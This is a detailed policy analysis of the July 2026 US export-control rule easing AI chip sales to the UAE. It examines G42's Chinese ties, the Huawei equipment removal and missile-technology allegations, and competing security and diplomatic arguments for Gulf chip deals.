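G42 can also order as many chips as it likes until April. When the US Commerce Department approved chips for the company in November 2025, it set a maximum and imposed security and reporting requirements. The July rule does neither, and because G42 does not need a licence, BIS cannot use one to impose conditions. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system through which American officials could check for improper use of its clusters. The July rule does not make G42's approval depend on that system.

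G42's approval is narrower than Microsoft's because G42 cannot use STA. BIS gave the American companies STA partly so that they could import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and can import the chips freely, but it may need a licence for the cameras.

All approved buyers remain subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports for certain uses and users. In November 2026, BIS added limits on remote access to that part. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limits apply once a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or the other places covered. That is about 760 H100s. If G42 wanted to rent more than this to a Chinese company for AI training, its place on the July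 list would not exempt it from the limits. A data centre that was already doing so when BIS issued the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

An unlisted Emirati company, such as a private software firm in Dubai, gains little. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* stresses that exports to such buyers still require a licence even though the UAE is now in A:5. The company can have its supplier apply for one, as before, or use the 30-day route. It could also rent computing power from Microsoft or G42, since the rule puts no explicit limit on Emirati cloud customers. Renting will be the easiest option for many companies, and it would leave American operators and G42 in control of most of the country's advanced chips.

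### G42's deadline to become a US company

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies". If they do not, they must apply through the 30-day route to keep their approved status, so missing the deadline would not bar G42 permanently. Under a note to the list, their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would have to act before then even if the companies had become American.

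The Federal Register's text gives the deadline as 6 April throughout, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives it as 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on 14 July.

BIS did not define what counts as a US company. It could be a company incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or mostly owned by Americans, and these definitions would require very different changes at G42. Minority American investment is evidently not enough, because BIS called G42 and Core42 "UAE-based" even though Microsoft has held a stake in G42 since 2024 and the private equity firm Silver Lake is also an investor.

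Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Century's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* relayed a Bloomberg report from early September that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Bloomberg then reported on 4 September that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips. TNW's account of that story mentions setting up a new company in the United States as another option.

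Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. As of early December 2026, with about four months left, no sale, move or BIS extension appears to have been announced.

A sale would be a much larger concession than giving up Huawei, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and the company is central to the UAE's plans for AI. It would also be an unusual condition. Removing Chinese equipment changes G42's foreign relationships and guarding chips better changes its security, but a new majority owner might change neither. American ownership would probably make it easier for US courts and regulators to reach G42's managers and records, which would help somewhat if something went wrong. But it would not help BIS judge how well G42 protects its data centres or what its customers do there.

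BIS has used companies' nationality in place of such information elsewhere. Its November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American-headquartered companies if exporters meet reporting requirements. The July rule gives the eight American companies a similar exemption for chips going to the UAE, but without a reporting requirement.

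The UAE government has also made a security commitment. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that in November the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The declaration may not influence BIS much when it decides on G42, because Singapore signed it too, and BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk in the rule it filed on the day of Combs's report.

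### The reasons BIS gave

BIS begins its case for the rule by saying that the United States and the UAE have worked together for decades against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It adds that Washington made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. It also credits the UAE with a "key role" in advancing American interests during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US military campaign against Iran, but doesn't describe what the UAE did. The Commerce Department's announcement seems to have had the same emphasis (Combs 2026, *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership*). TNW also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

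BIS also calls the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and a major source of foreign direct investment, "valued at over $1 trillion". It does not explain how it reached that number or whether the figure includes promised money, such as the UAE's ten-year investment pledge.

The last reason BIS gives is the UAE's own export controls. BIS describes the country as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and says that a BIS export control officer stationed there works with Emirati authorities to stop illicit buyers from diverting them. Of the stated reasons, only this one bears directly on whether chips will be diverted. BIS gives no evidence for it, such as the number of inspections or seizures, and does not discuss AI chips in particular.

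The rule names China only in a footnote about nuclear suppliers, and BIS does not mention Huawei or say whether G42 has kept its promises to leave Chinese suppliers. Officials may well have checked this privately. Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. But the stated reason for treating the UAE better in July 2026 is its help against Iran, whereas in 2023 American officials had mostly asked G42 to move away from China.

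In the rule, BIS does not mention any danger from AI itself, such as accidents, loss of control, the theft of model weights or the use of AI to build weapons. It refers to AI mainly as a field of cooperation between the two governments, a sector that attracts Emirati investment and the business of the approved companies. Its only policy limit on the UAE's new access to chips is that this access should not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States.

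The omission is not conclusive, since BIS has less reason to discuss dangers when it relaxes controls for a partner than when it tightens them. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, maintains that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). But BIS had discussed misuse and accidental harm at length in the Diffusion Rule, when it was deciding which countries could have chips. In November 2026 it also warned that advanced AI could help a hostile country's military and intelligence services to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. That warning concerned Chinese customers of foreign data centres. BIS made no comparable assessment in July of what the Emirati armed forces, whose purchases it had just freed from licensing, might do with the same chips.

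## The view that cutting Chinese ties is a real security measure

The American officials and analysts who wanted G42 to break with Huawei saw the demand as a security measure rather than a test of loyalty. They believed that a Chinese supplier, partner or customer could gain access to the American technology in an Emirati data centre, and that G42 could prevent this by cutting ties with that company.

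Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* in June 2024 that the United States wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has troops or strong economic partnerships, both to protect American data and to keep advanced technology from competitors. G42 had worked for years with an "untrusted vendor", Huawei, and Chhabra expected G42 to need time to replace the infrastructure and personnel that came with it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has pressed the same concern under both administrations, and has usually wanted stricter terms than either was willing to set.

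### How Chinese ties could expose chips and models

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the party's national security laws. If so, Chinese intelligence could demand help from Huawei's engineers in Abu Dhabi even if Huawei objected. Huawei has long denied American allegations that it has ties to China's military and exposes its customers to espionage, as Lim (2024) notes in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*.

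The access a supplier could gain depends on what it sells. A data centre has servers that hold the AI chips, storage that holds model weights and customers' data, switches that connect the two, and separate systems for cooling, power and cameras. Someone who controls a switch's software can copy any unencrypted traffic that passes through it. The manufacturer can change that software long after the sale because the equipment needs updates. A maintenance contract may be more useful to a spy than a hidden flaw, since it gives engineers passwords, remote connections and a reason to be in the building. Even a cooling controller can provide a route to the servers if it shares a network with them.

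Copying a model would not take long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 minutes. A careful thief would go more slowly to avoid attention. Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit prevents much of this theft, but the chips have to work on decrypted weights, so an insider with full control of the servers is harder to stop.

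None of this would let Huawei physically take Nvidia chips. The risk to the chips comes more from customers and affiliates. In a January 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) warned that Huawei might obtain advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners like G42, and that American products sold to G42 might reach its affiliates in China.

The Wire China, a business magazine, found two Chinese subsidiaries of G42 in corporate records. G42's chief investment officer ran both, and he had previously been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the United States sanctioned in 2019. A manager with contacts on both sides could approve a Chinese customer without proper checks, or tell that customer which checks were weak. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, admitted in November 2023 that once data or models reach a client, "you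 don't have that type of control anymore" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

The security case for cutting G42's Chinese investments is weaker. G42's shares in ByteDance gave ByteDance no access to its servers, though a stake in ByteDance's profits might have given G42 a motive to help. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues instead that Gulf money helps Chinese AI companies grow while the US government restricts American investors. Its example is Saudi Aramco's venture arm, which joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024. That objection is a reason to limit the investments, but it has little to do with whether a data centre in Abu Dhabi is secure.

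The best argument for considering a buyer's ties as well as its security measures is that the buyer runs most of those measures itself. G42 screens its own customers and monitors its own servers. If it wanted to help a Chinese partner, it could probably get around its own checks, and an inspector might never notice. Its business relationships are some evidence of its intentions, which are otherwise hard to observe. A leak could also be permanent, as BIS argued in the Diffusion Rule. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a similar point when he opposed the November 2025 chip approvals (Select Committee Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). If the harm is permanent and hard to detect, it makes sense to act before there is proof.

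But removing Huawei closes only some of the routes, because Chinese intelligence could also attack a data centre full of American equipment. Researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024 for *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They found the security plausible by commercial standards, but those standards mostly address privacy and cybercrime, not attacks by a state. The paper also cites a RAND analysis that found AI companies and cloud providers in both countries protect model weights less well than they need to.

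### The intelligence about G42

Most of the public evidence that G42 was a risk comes from unnamed American officials. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the Biden administration had been pressing G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. Officials feared that American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42.

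When asked about the story two days later, Xiao said he had not finished reading it. Gordon reports that another G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told the Times that the company was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" and that it complied fully with regulations. These accounts of the story describe what officials feared G42 might do, but do not identify any chip, dataset or model that it had passed to China.

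The Select Committee's letter followed five weeks later. In it, Mike Gallagher, then the committee's chairman, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. He wrote that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that materially supported Chinese human rights abuses and the Chinese military's use of civilian technology.

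The letter rests partly on unnamed "documents reviewed by the Committee" and on press reports, including the Times story, so it is not fully independent evidence. Some of the links it describes are well documented. BIS had already listed subsidiaries of G42's partner BGI, and The Wire China found that Pegasus, an Emirati company that Xiao headed before G42, had agreed in 2017 to develop surveillance and "smart city" technology with Huawei. But the letter says only that American products were at risk of diversion.

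### The missile report

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two of the Financial Times's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

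G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the sources' motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025). Huawei's general denial of military ties, if true, would also rule out its alleged role. The newspaper's sources did not establish whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

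Some later accounts go further. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, says intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology". Neither Middle East Eye nor The Week says the technology was American, and The Week says it is unclear what G42 shared. The technology's origin matters because passing on someone else's controlled technology would be a much closer precedent for diverting Nvidia chips than sharing software that G42 had developed itself.

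If the report is accurate, it is the strongest public evidence for this view, because it describes technology moving from G42 through Huawei to the Chinese military. However, it is better evidence for cutting business relationships than for removing equipment. G42 reportedly handed the technology over, so Huawei did not need a hidden way into its servers. The episode also took place before G42 promised to break with its Chinese suppliers, so it reveals little about how the company has behaved since.

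The intelligence helps explain why the Biden administration imposed conditions. According to The Week, it set off a fierce debate over whether to work more closely with the UAE if it agreed to stop working with China. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, reportedly told senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out". The demand to leave Huawei was therefore at least partly a response to a specific suspicion about the UAE.

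*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, calls G42's role in the transfer unconfirmed but recommends a further intelligence review. During that review, it says, the administration should consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licences. The Commerce Department approved G42's 35,000 chips less than four weeks after the Financial Times story. The department did not say whether it had looked into the allegation.

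### Where the Chinese investments went

G42 said repeatedly that it had given up its Chinese investments. A representative told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and in xFusion and Honor, two former Huawei businesses. In February 2024 its investment arm, 42XFund, told the Financial Times that it had divested all its holdings in China. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence* reports that Xiao told Bloomberg the same and added that G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence there. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

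Five months later, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes on AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate had taken over the management of 42XFund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, according to people familiar with the matter. That is hard to reconcile with a sale to outsiders. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns a majority of that company and is also G42's parent. The investments had left G42 but stayed within the sheikh's group of companies.

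G42 may still have kept its promise about its Chinese assets. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what the company had promised, but the transfer was enough if G42 had promised only not to hold the assets itself. CSIS calls the result "more of a reorganization than true divestment". The Senate Banking Democrats go further, saying reporting suggests that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing.

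The transfer probably reduced contact between G42's own staff and Chinese companies, especially if G42 closed its offices in China. But it left the sheikh's financial interest in those companies unchanged, and he still chairs G42. It also did nothing to stop Emirati money from helping Chinese technology firms. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) evidently did not think G42's sale had settled the matter, because in June 2025 it asked Lutnick to bar Emirati funds, including Lunate, from investing in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies.

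CSIS also notes that Lunate advertised a fund that tracks an index of Chinese shares, with large holdings in Alibaba and Meituan. This is much weaker evidence, since investors worldwide own such funds and gain almost no influence over the companies in them.

### How much Huawei equipment G42 removed

There is better evidence that G42 removed Huawei hardware than that it gave up its investments, but most of it comes from G42 and Microsoft, the two companies with the most to gain. The New York Times reported in 2024 that G42's agreement with Microsoft required it to remove Chinese equipment, according to Fast Company Middle East's *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties*. Later that year, a G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, including Huawei's. Microsoft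 officials told the researchers that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being "stripped and discarded".

If the figure is roughly right, G42 made much more than a gesture, although one of its representatives admitted that a sizeable part of the equipment had already lost much of its value. But the figure covers only what G42 took out, and nobody has published an inventory of what it had before or what remained afterwards. Microsoft's staff saw removal under way, but that does not show that G42 finished it. Microsoft was also an investor in G42 and needed chip licences for the UAE, so it had good reason to report progress. The UAE government paid the travel costs of some members of the CSIS delegation. CSIS says the government had no input into the paper, which is openly sceptical of Emirati claims in several places.

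By October 2025, G42's data centres in the UAE used only hardware from Western countries, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 physically separates the computing equipment from cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker cannot use a flaw in one to reach the other. It also bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites and watches for unusual use that might mean a customer is training a very large model. These measures correspond quite closely to the routes that worried American officials. However, the account comes mostly from G42 itself, and Semafor published it while the company was seeking export licences.

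The US government had no public inspection scheme to confirm any of this. When the moderator at the 2024 event asked Chhabra how the government would enforce a pledge to drop Huawei, he said it would vary. In some cases US officials would talk to the other government, and in others an American vendor would want its own assurances because it hoped to keep working with the US government. In G42's case, that vendor was Microsoft.

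CSIS finds it suspicious that China did not publicly object when G42 removed Huawei's equipment, since China has retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. CSIS suggests there may have been a quiet understanding. The same paper contains a simpler explanation, which is that Huawei was still trying to win back Emirati customers and public retaliation would have made that harder. Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024.

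A more serious problem is that G42's promises cover only G42. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to make its networks, including its data centres, more energy-efficient. At the time, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. It announced a year later that it would sell the stake. CSIS does not claim that Huawei equipment got into Microsoft's buildings this way, but a company that has cut its own Chinese ties can still be linked to Chinese firms through a shareholder or contractor.

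In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed conditions on whole countries. Countries with a Chinese military base would get no advanced American chips, and those hosting Huawei's cloud infrastructure would face restrictions on receiving the weights of powerful closed models. These conditions would catch indirect links, but they would also penalise buyers for equipment in buildings unconnected to them. Lawfare reports that the Saudi government uses Huawei Cloud, so Saudi Arabia could fall under the second condition however well Humain guards its own servers.

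### From national security to safety

The arguments so far are about national security, specifically keeping American technology from China. In its June 2025 letter to Lutnick, the Select Committee also made two points that would count as safety arguments, one about misuse and one about racing. The committee worries, as BIS did in the Diffusion Rule, that non-experts could use AI to help build biological weapons, and adds that they could get Chinese models through exports, licensing or leaks. It also cited Vice President JD Vance's warning that the United States might be unable to pause the development of dangerous AI on its own, because China could leap ahead. A longer and more secure American lead would therefore leave more room for safeguards.

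The misuse argument assumes that Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to let dangerous models spread, and that chips or weights from the Gulf would make those models more dangerous. The first assumption has some support, because Chinese companies publish the weights of very strong models, although American companies such as Meta have done so too. CSIS reports that one of these Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, led executives at two leading American AI companies to reassess how far ahead they were. But these releases also weaken the second assumption, because anyone can already download the models, and Chinese companies developed them despite the export controls. Keeping Gulf data centres out of Chinese hands prevents misuse only if the next dangerous capability needs more computing power than China can get elsewhere, or if it first appears in an American model whose weights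 a thief could copy there.

The racing argument works only if someone uses the lead for safety. The committee's letter has eight recommendations, and none would require an American developer to test a model or delay its release. The letter asks for a ban on Chinese equipment and Chinese access in data centres that use American technology, limits on how much computing power can be located abroad, and a requirement that partner countries "choose sides". The argument also depends on China falling behind once it is excluded, rather than putting more money into its own chips and rushing to catch up. If China rushed, both American and Chinese developers would feel more pressure to hurry.

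The committee recommends that all frontier models be trained in the United States, partly so that partners do not become independent centres of development. Whatever one assumes about China, this could reduce racing, because fewer competitors at the frontier might find it easier to agree on a slower pace. But it would restrict the UAE just as much if the country had never bought anything from Huawei.

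Both arguments also leave out misuse by the buyer. The Wire China writes that Xiao and G42 were involved in creating ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used to spy on millions of phones, according to a New York Times investigation. G42 could remove all its Chinese equipment and still use American chips for surveillance. When the moderator at the 2024 event asked whether Gulf governments might use AI to violate human rights, Maher Bitar, a White House official, did not answer directly but said the administration was "wrestling with" the issue. According to CSIS, the Microsoft agreement reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. Washington could ask the same of a buyer with no Chinese ties.

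## The view that chip access should win partners and markets

Other defenders of the Gulf deals argue that the United States has chips other countries want and should sell them to friendly states on terms that bring those states closer. They do not claim that the deals make AI safer. The Trump administration makes this argument openly, as do many chip and cloud companies and analysts such as Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute.

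David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this case on television in May 2025, a week after the president's Gulf tour. He said that rejecting the UAE and Saudi Arabia would drive them "into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's infrastructure programme abroad. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East* also quotes him as wanting the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI". A sceptical Fast Company article, *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025), reports that he has also argued that AI diplomacy shuts China out of the Middle East.

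### The American technology stack

A technology stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs: chips, the data centres and cloud services that run on them, models, and applications. Exporting the American stack is official US policy, and President Trump issued an executive order to promote it in 2025. Supporters hope that a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips will train its engineers on American software and rent from American cloud companies. After a few years, switching to a Chinese supplier would mean rewriting software and retraining staff.

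Gulf buyers also have to keep buying new chips, because a company cannot stay near the frontier on chips it bought three years ago. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman points out that advanced chips have only a short period of peak performance before the next generation arrives. He uses this to argue for faster deliveries, but the need for repeat purchases also helps Washington.

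Soliman calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the contest with China as a marathon in which the country with the most computing power leads. Gulf data centres would add to American computing power, and American companies could use them to serve customers in Asia and Africa. Building in the Gulf would also get around constraints at home. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) notes that slow permits and a lack of grid power severely limit new data centres in the United States, whereas the Gulf has money, energy and accommodating regulators.

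Leading cloud companies and model developers similarly argued that the Diffusion Rule would stifle American innovation and push Tier 2 countries towards Chinese infrastructure. Chipmakers also point to lost revenue. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China over a year, compared with more than $61 billion in the United States, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* attributes most of that gap to export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could have reinvested the lost revenue in American jobs and innovation. These companies gain from looser rules. The AI developer Anthropic, however, publicly supported the Diffusion Rule.

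The war with Iran has weakened the case for putting the data centres in the Gulf. Before the war, according to a model that Just Security describes, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. In the same model, a data centre in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States if the war causes a six-month delay, raises construction costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10 per cent and adds yearly war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending. When Just Security published this in the summer, Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. The war has done less to weaken the argument about capital, because Gulf investors can pay for data centres in Texas as easily as in Abu Dhabi.

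Supporters of this view do not need to show that the controls reduce accidents or misuse. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". If Washington uses chip controls as leverage, the purpose of the controls is to favour friendly buyers. Under this view, refusing a careful buyer because of its foreign policy is ordinary diplomacy, even though it would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

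This view still requires some security, because a chip that reaches a Chinese military laboratory would help a US rival. Sacks told Fox Business that the Gulf deals had "extensive security requirements". But the view gives Washington little reason to care how safely a friendly buyer trains or uses its models. It avoids the charge of hypocrisy by giving up the safety rationale, so people who want compute controls for safety reasons can't rely on it.

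### Whether China could supply the Gulf

Sacks's warning depends on China having chips to sell, and in 2025 it had few to spare. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, according to public reports cited by Just Security. The US Commerce Department estimated half as many for 2025. The first planned deployment outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

In July 2025 Huawei was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of an older chip, the Ascend 910B. It had completed no deals, and Emirati interest was muted, according to Kaohoon International's *Huawei to Dominate AI Chip Markets in SEA and Middle East*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Advisor Perspectives' *Huawei Seeks AI Chip in Middle East* (2025) reports that Trump officials who favoured American chip sales to the Gulf took Huawei's efforts as a further reason to approve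 them. The offers could equally have reassured these officials, since Huawei was offering only a few thousand chips while the UAE was reportedly negotiating for 500,000 American ones a year.

The difference in quality widens the gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025. At that ratio, the 35,000 GB300s the Commerce Department approved for G42 match about 175,000 of Huawei's best chips, or nearly half of its 2025 output on the higher public estimate. Matching 500,000 GB300s a year would take 2.5 million Huawei chips, about six times its 2025 output on the same estimate.

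McGuire also projected production to 2027, with a median case for Huawei and a high case that doubles it:

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

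McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls on China, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. There seems to be no public count of Huawei's exports in 2026, but available reports suggest the company is still short of chips. In June the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America told the South China Morning Post that the company was studying whether to use its newest chips there. He gave no timeline and said deployment was "still in the early stages" even in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

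By September Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers. It had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes 500,000 Ascend 950-generation chips in 2026, so this project alone would take about a third of them. According to ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, any chip China sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer for use at home.

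Beijing could still decide to supply a foreign customer even if that left China short of chips. It backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology and could probably spare 10,000 or 20,000 chips for a prominent Gulf project. Just Security suggested in 2025 that China might use such small deals, with DeepSeek's models running on Huawei hardware, to make users dependent on its technology. But China could not have replaced the American offer, and McGuire had found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China.

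Sacks's argument is more plausible over a longer period. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the Ascend 970 in 2028, and says each generation will double the computing power of the last. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks the effective gap with Nvidia is already narrowing, because Huawei is getting better at linking many weaker chips together. American sales to China itself could also free some Chinese chips for export, as McGuire warns. If Huawei will be a serious exporter by 2030, American companies have good reason to win Gulf customers now. But selling early didn't require Washington to accept weak terms, and the United States can ask for good ones while the Gulf has no other large supplier.

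### The Lawfare proposals

A 2025 Lawfare article accepts that the Gulf deals could extend American influence, but argues that much of their value depends on what Washington demands next. It attributes American leverage to China's shortage of chips, whereas Sacks had warned that China was ready to step in.

One proposal would make continued access to chips depend on limits to Emirati and Saudi investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Another would have Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. For the UAE, the article cites TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, which ran on Tencent's cloud. A third would require Gulf companies that receive advanced chips to reduce their operations with Chinese firms and their dependence on Chinese suppliers.

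Lawfare also supports matching Gulf investment in American data centres with American investment in the Gulf. It recommends that the UAE and Saudi Arabia finance data centres for American cloud companies in poorer countries, with Microsoft and G42's joint investment in Kenya as the model. China's government spends more than the American government on AI infrastructure abroad, and Gulf funds could make up some of the difference.

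These demands concern the parts of the stack where China is a real competitor. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have spent nearly a decade building data centres and supplying telecoms networks across the Gulf, and that much of this infrastructure is still in use. It also points to cheap, capable Chinese models that anyone can download. A Saudi company can run one of these models on Nvidia chips, so selling the hardware does not guarantee a market for American models.

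Saudi Arabia has given little public sign of moving away from Chinese technology. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ByteDance's cloud business was working with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily on its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East. Tencent announced investments at a conference in Riyadh. That month Saudi Arabia also turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic-language model, according to a headline accompanying Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). None of this breaks Humain's promise to avoid Huawei equipment, but it shows that Chinese companies still had access to the Saudi market ten months after the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain.

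It is uncertain how much more Washington could have obtained. Lawfare itself considers a complete Gulf break with Chinese AI unrealistic. China is one of the region's largest trading partners, and much of the money the Gulf states have promised to invest in the United States comes from oil sales to China, as Just Security notes. A demand to replace Tencent's cloud with Microsoft's would also look partly like a sales pitch. Supporters of the stack argument would not mind, since they want American companies to win the business, but the demand would be harder to present to Gulf governments as a security measure.

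Influence won through companies also depends on those companies. Huang had his own relationships with Gulf leaders, and Soliman told Hancock that Huang's departure from Nvidia "takes something off the table", although Soliman expects the existing partnerships to continue. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Nvidia to give more attention to end-use checks and announce fewer new deals. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States needs formal governance and oversight to turn the Gulf deals into a lasting advantage.

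### What the United States got for the July 2026 rule

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security (July 2026) that Washington obtained very little in return for that month's rule. The UAE's government and G42 received "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, while the UAE appeared to make no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Leber and colleagues find this especially odd in an administration that treats most diplomacy as a transaction.

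They also argue that under the rule Washington gave up means of control as well as chips, because G42's earlier licence conditions, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access, lapsed with the licence requirement. BIS has since closed part of this gap with its November rule, which did not need the UAE's consent. Washington has therefore kept more control than they feared, but the November rule does not restore the other security and reporting requirements.

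The administration answers that the UAE had already earned the easing of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents it as recognition of the country's defence partnership and wartime support. A July 2026 Hindustan Times headline more bluntly called the chips a reward for backing the war.

The UAE suffered for that support. According to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026), Iran had launched thousands of drone and missile strikes on the country by late March 2026. The Emirati ambassador nevertheless said that his country's $1.4 trillion investment plan would stay on track and might speed up. A partner that keeps its commitments under attack is valuable, and other governments will notice how Washington treats it. The UAE had also made concessions before it received many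 chips. G42 promised in 2023 to leave Chinese suppliers, but it had received only a first batch of chips when BIS issued the rule. On this account, the United States was late in supplying chips in return for concessions it had already received, which makes the lack of new promises less surprising.

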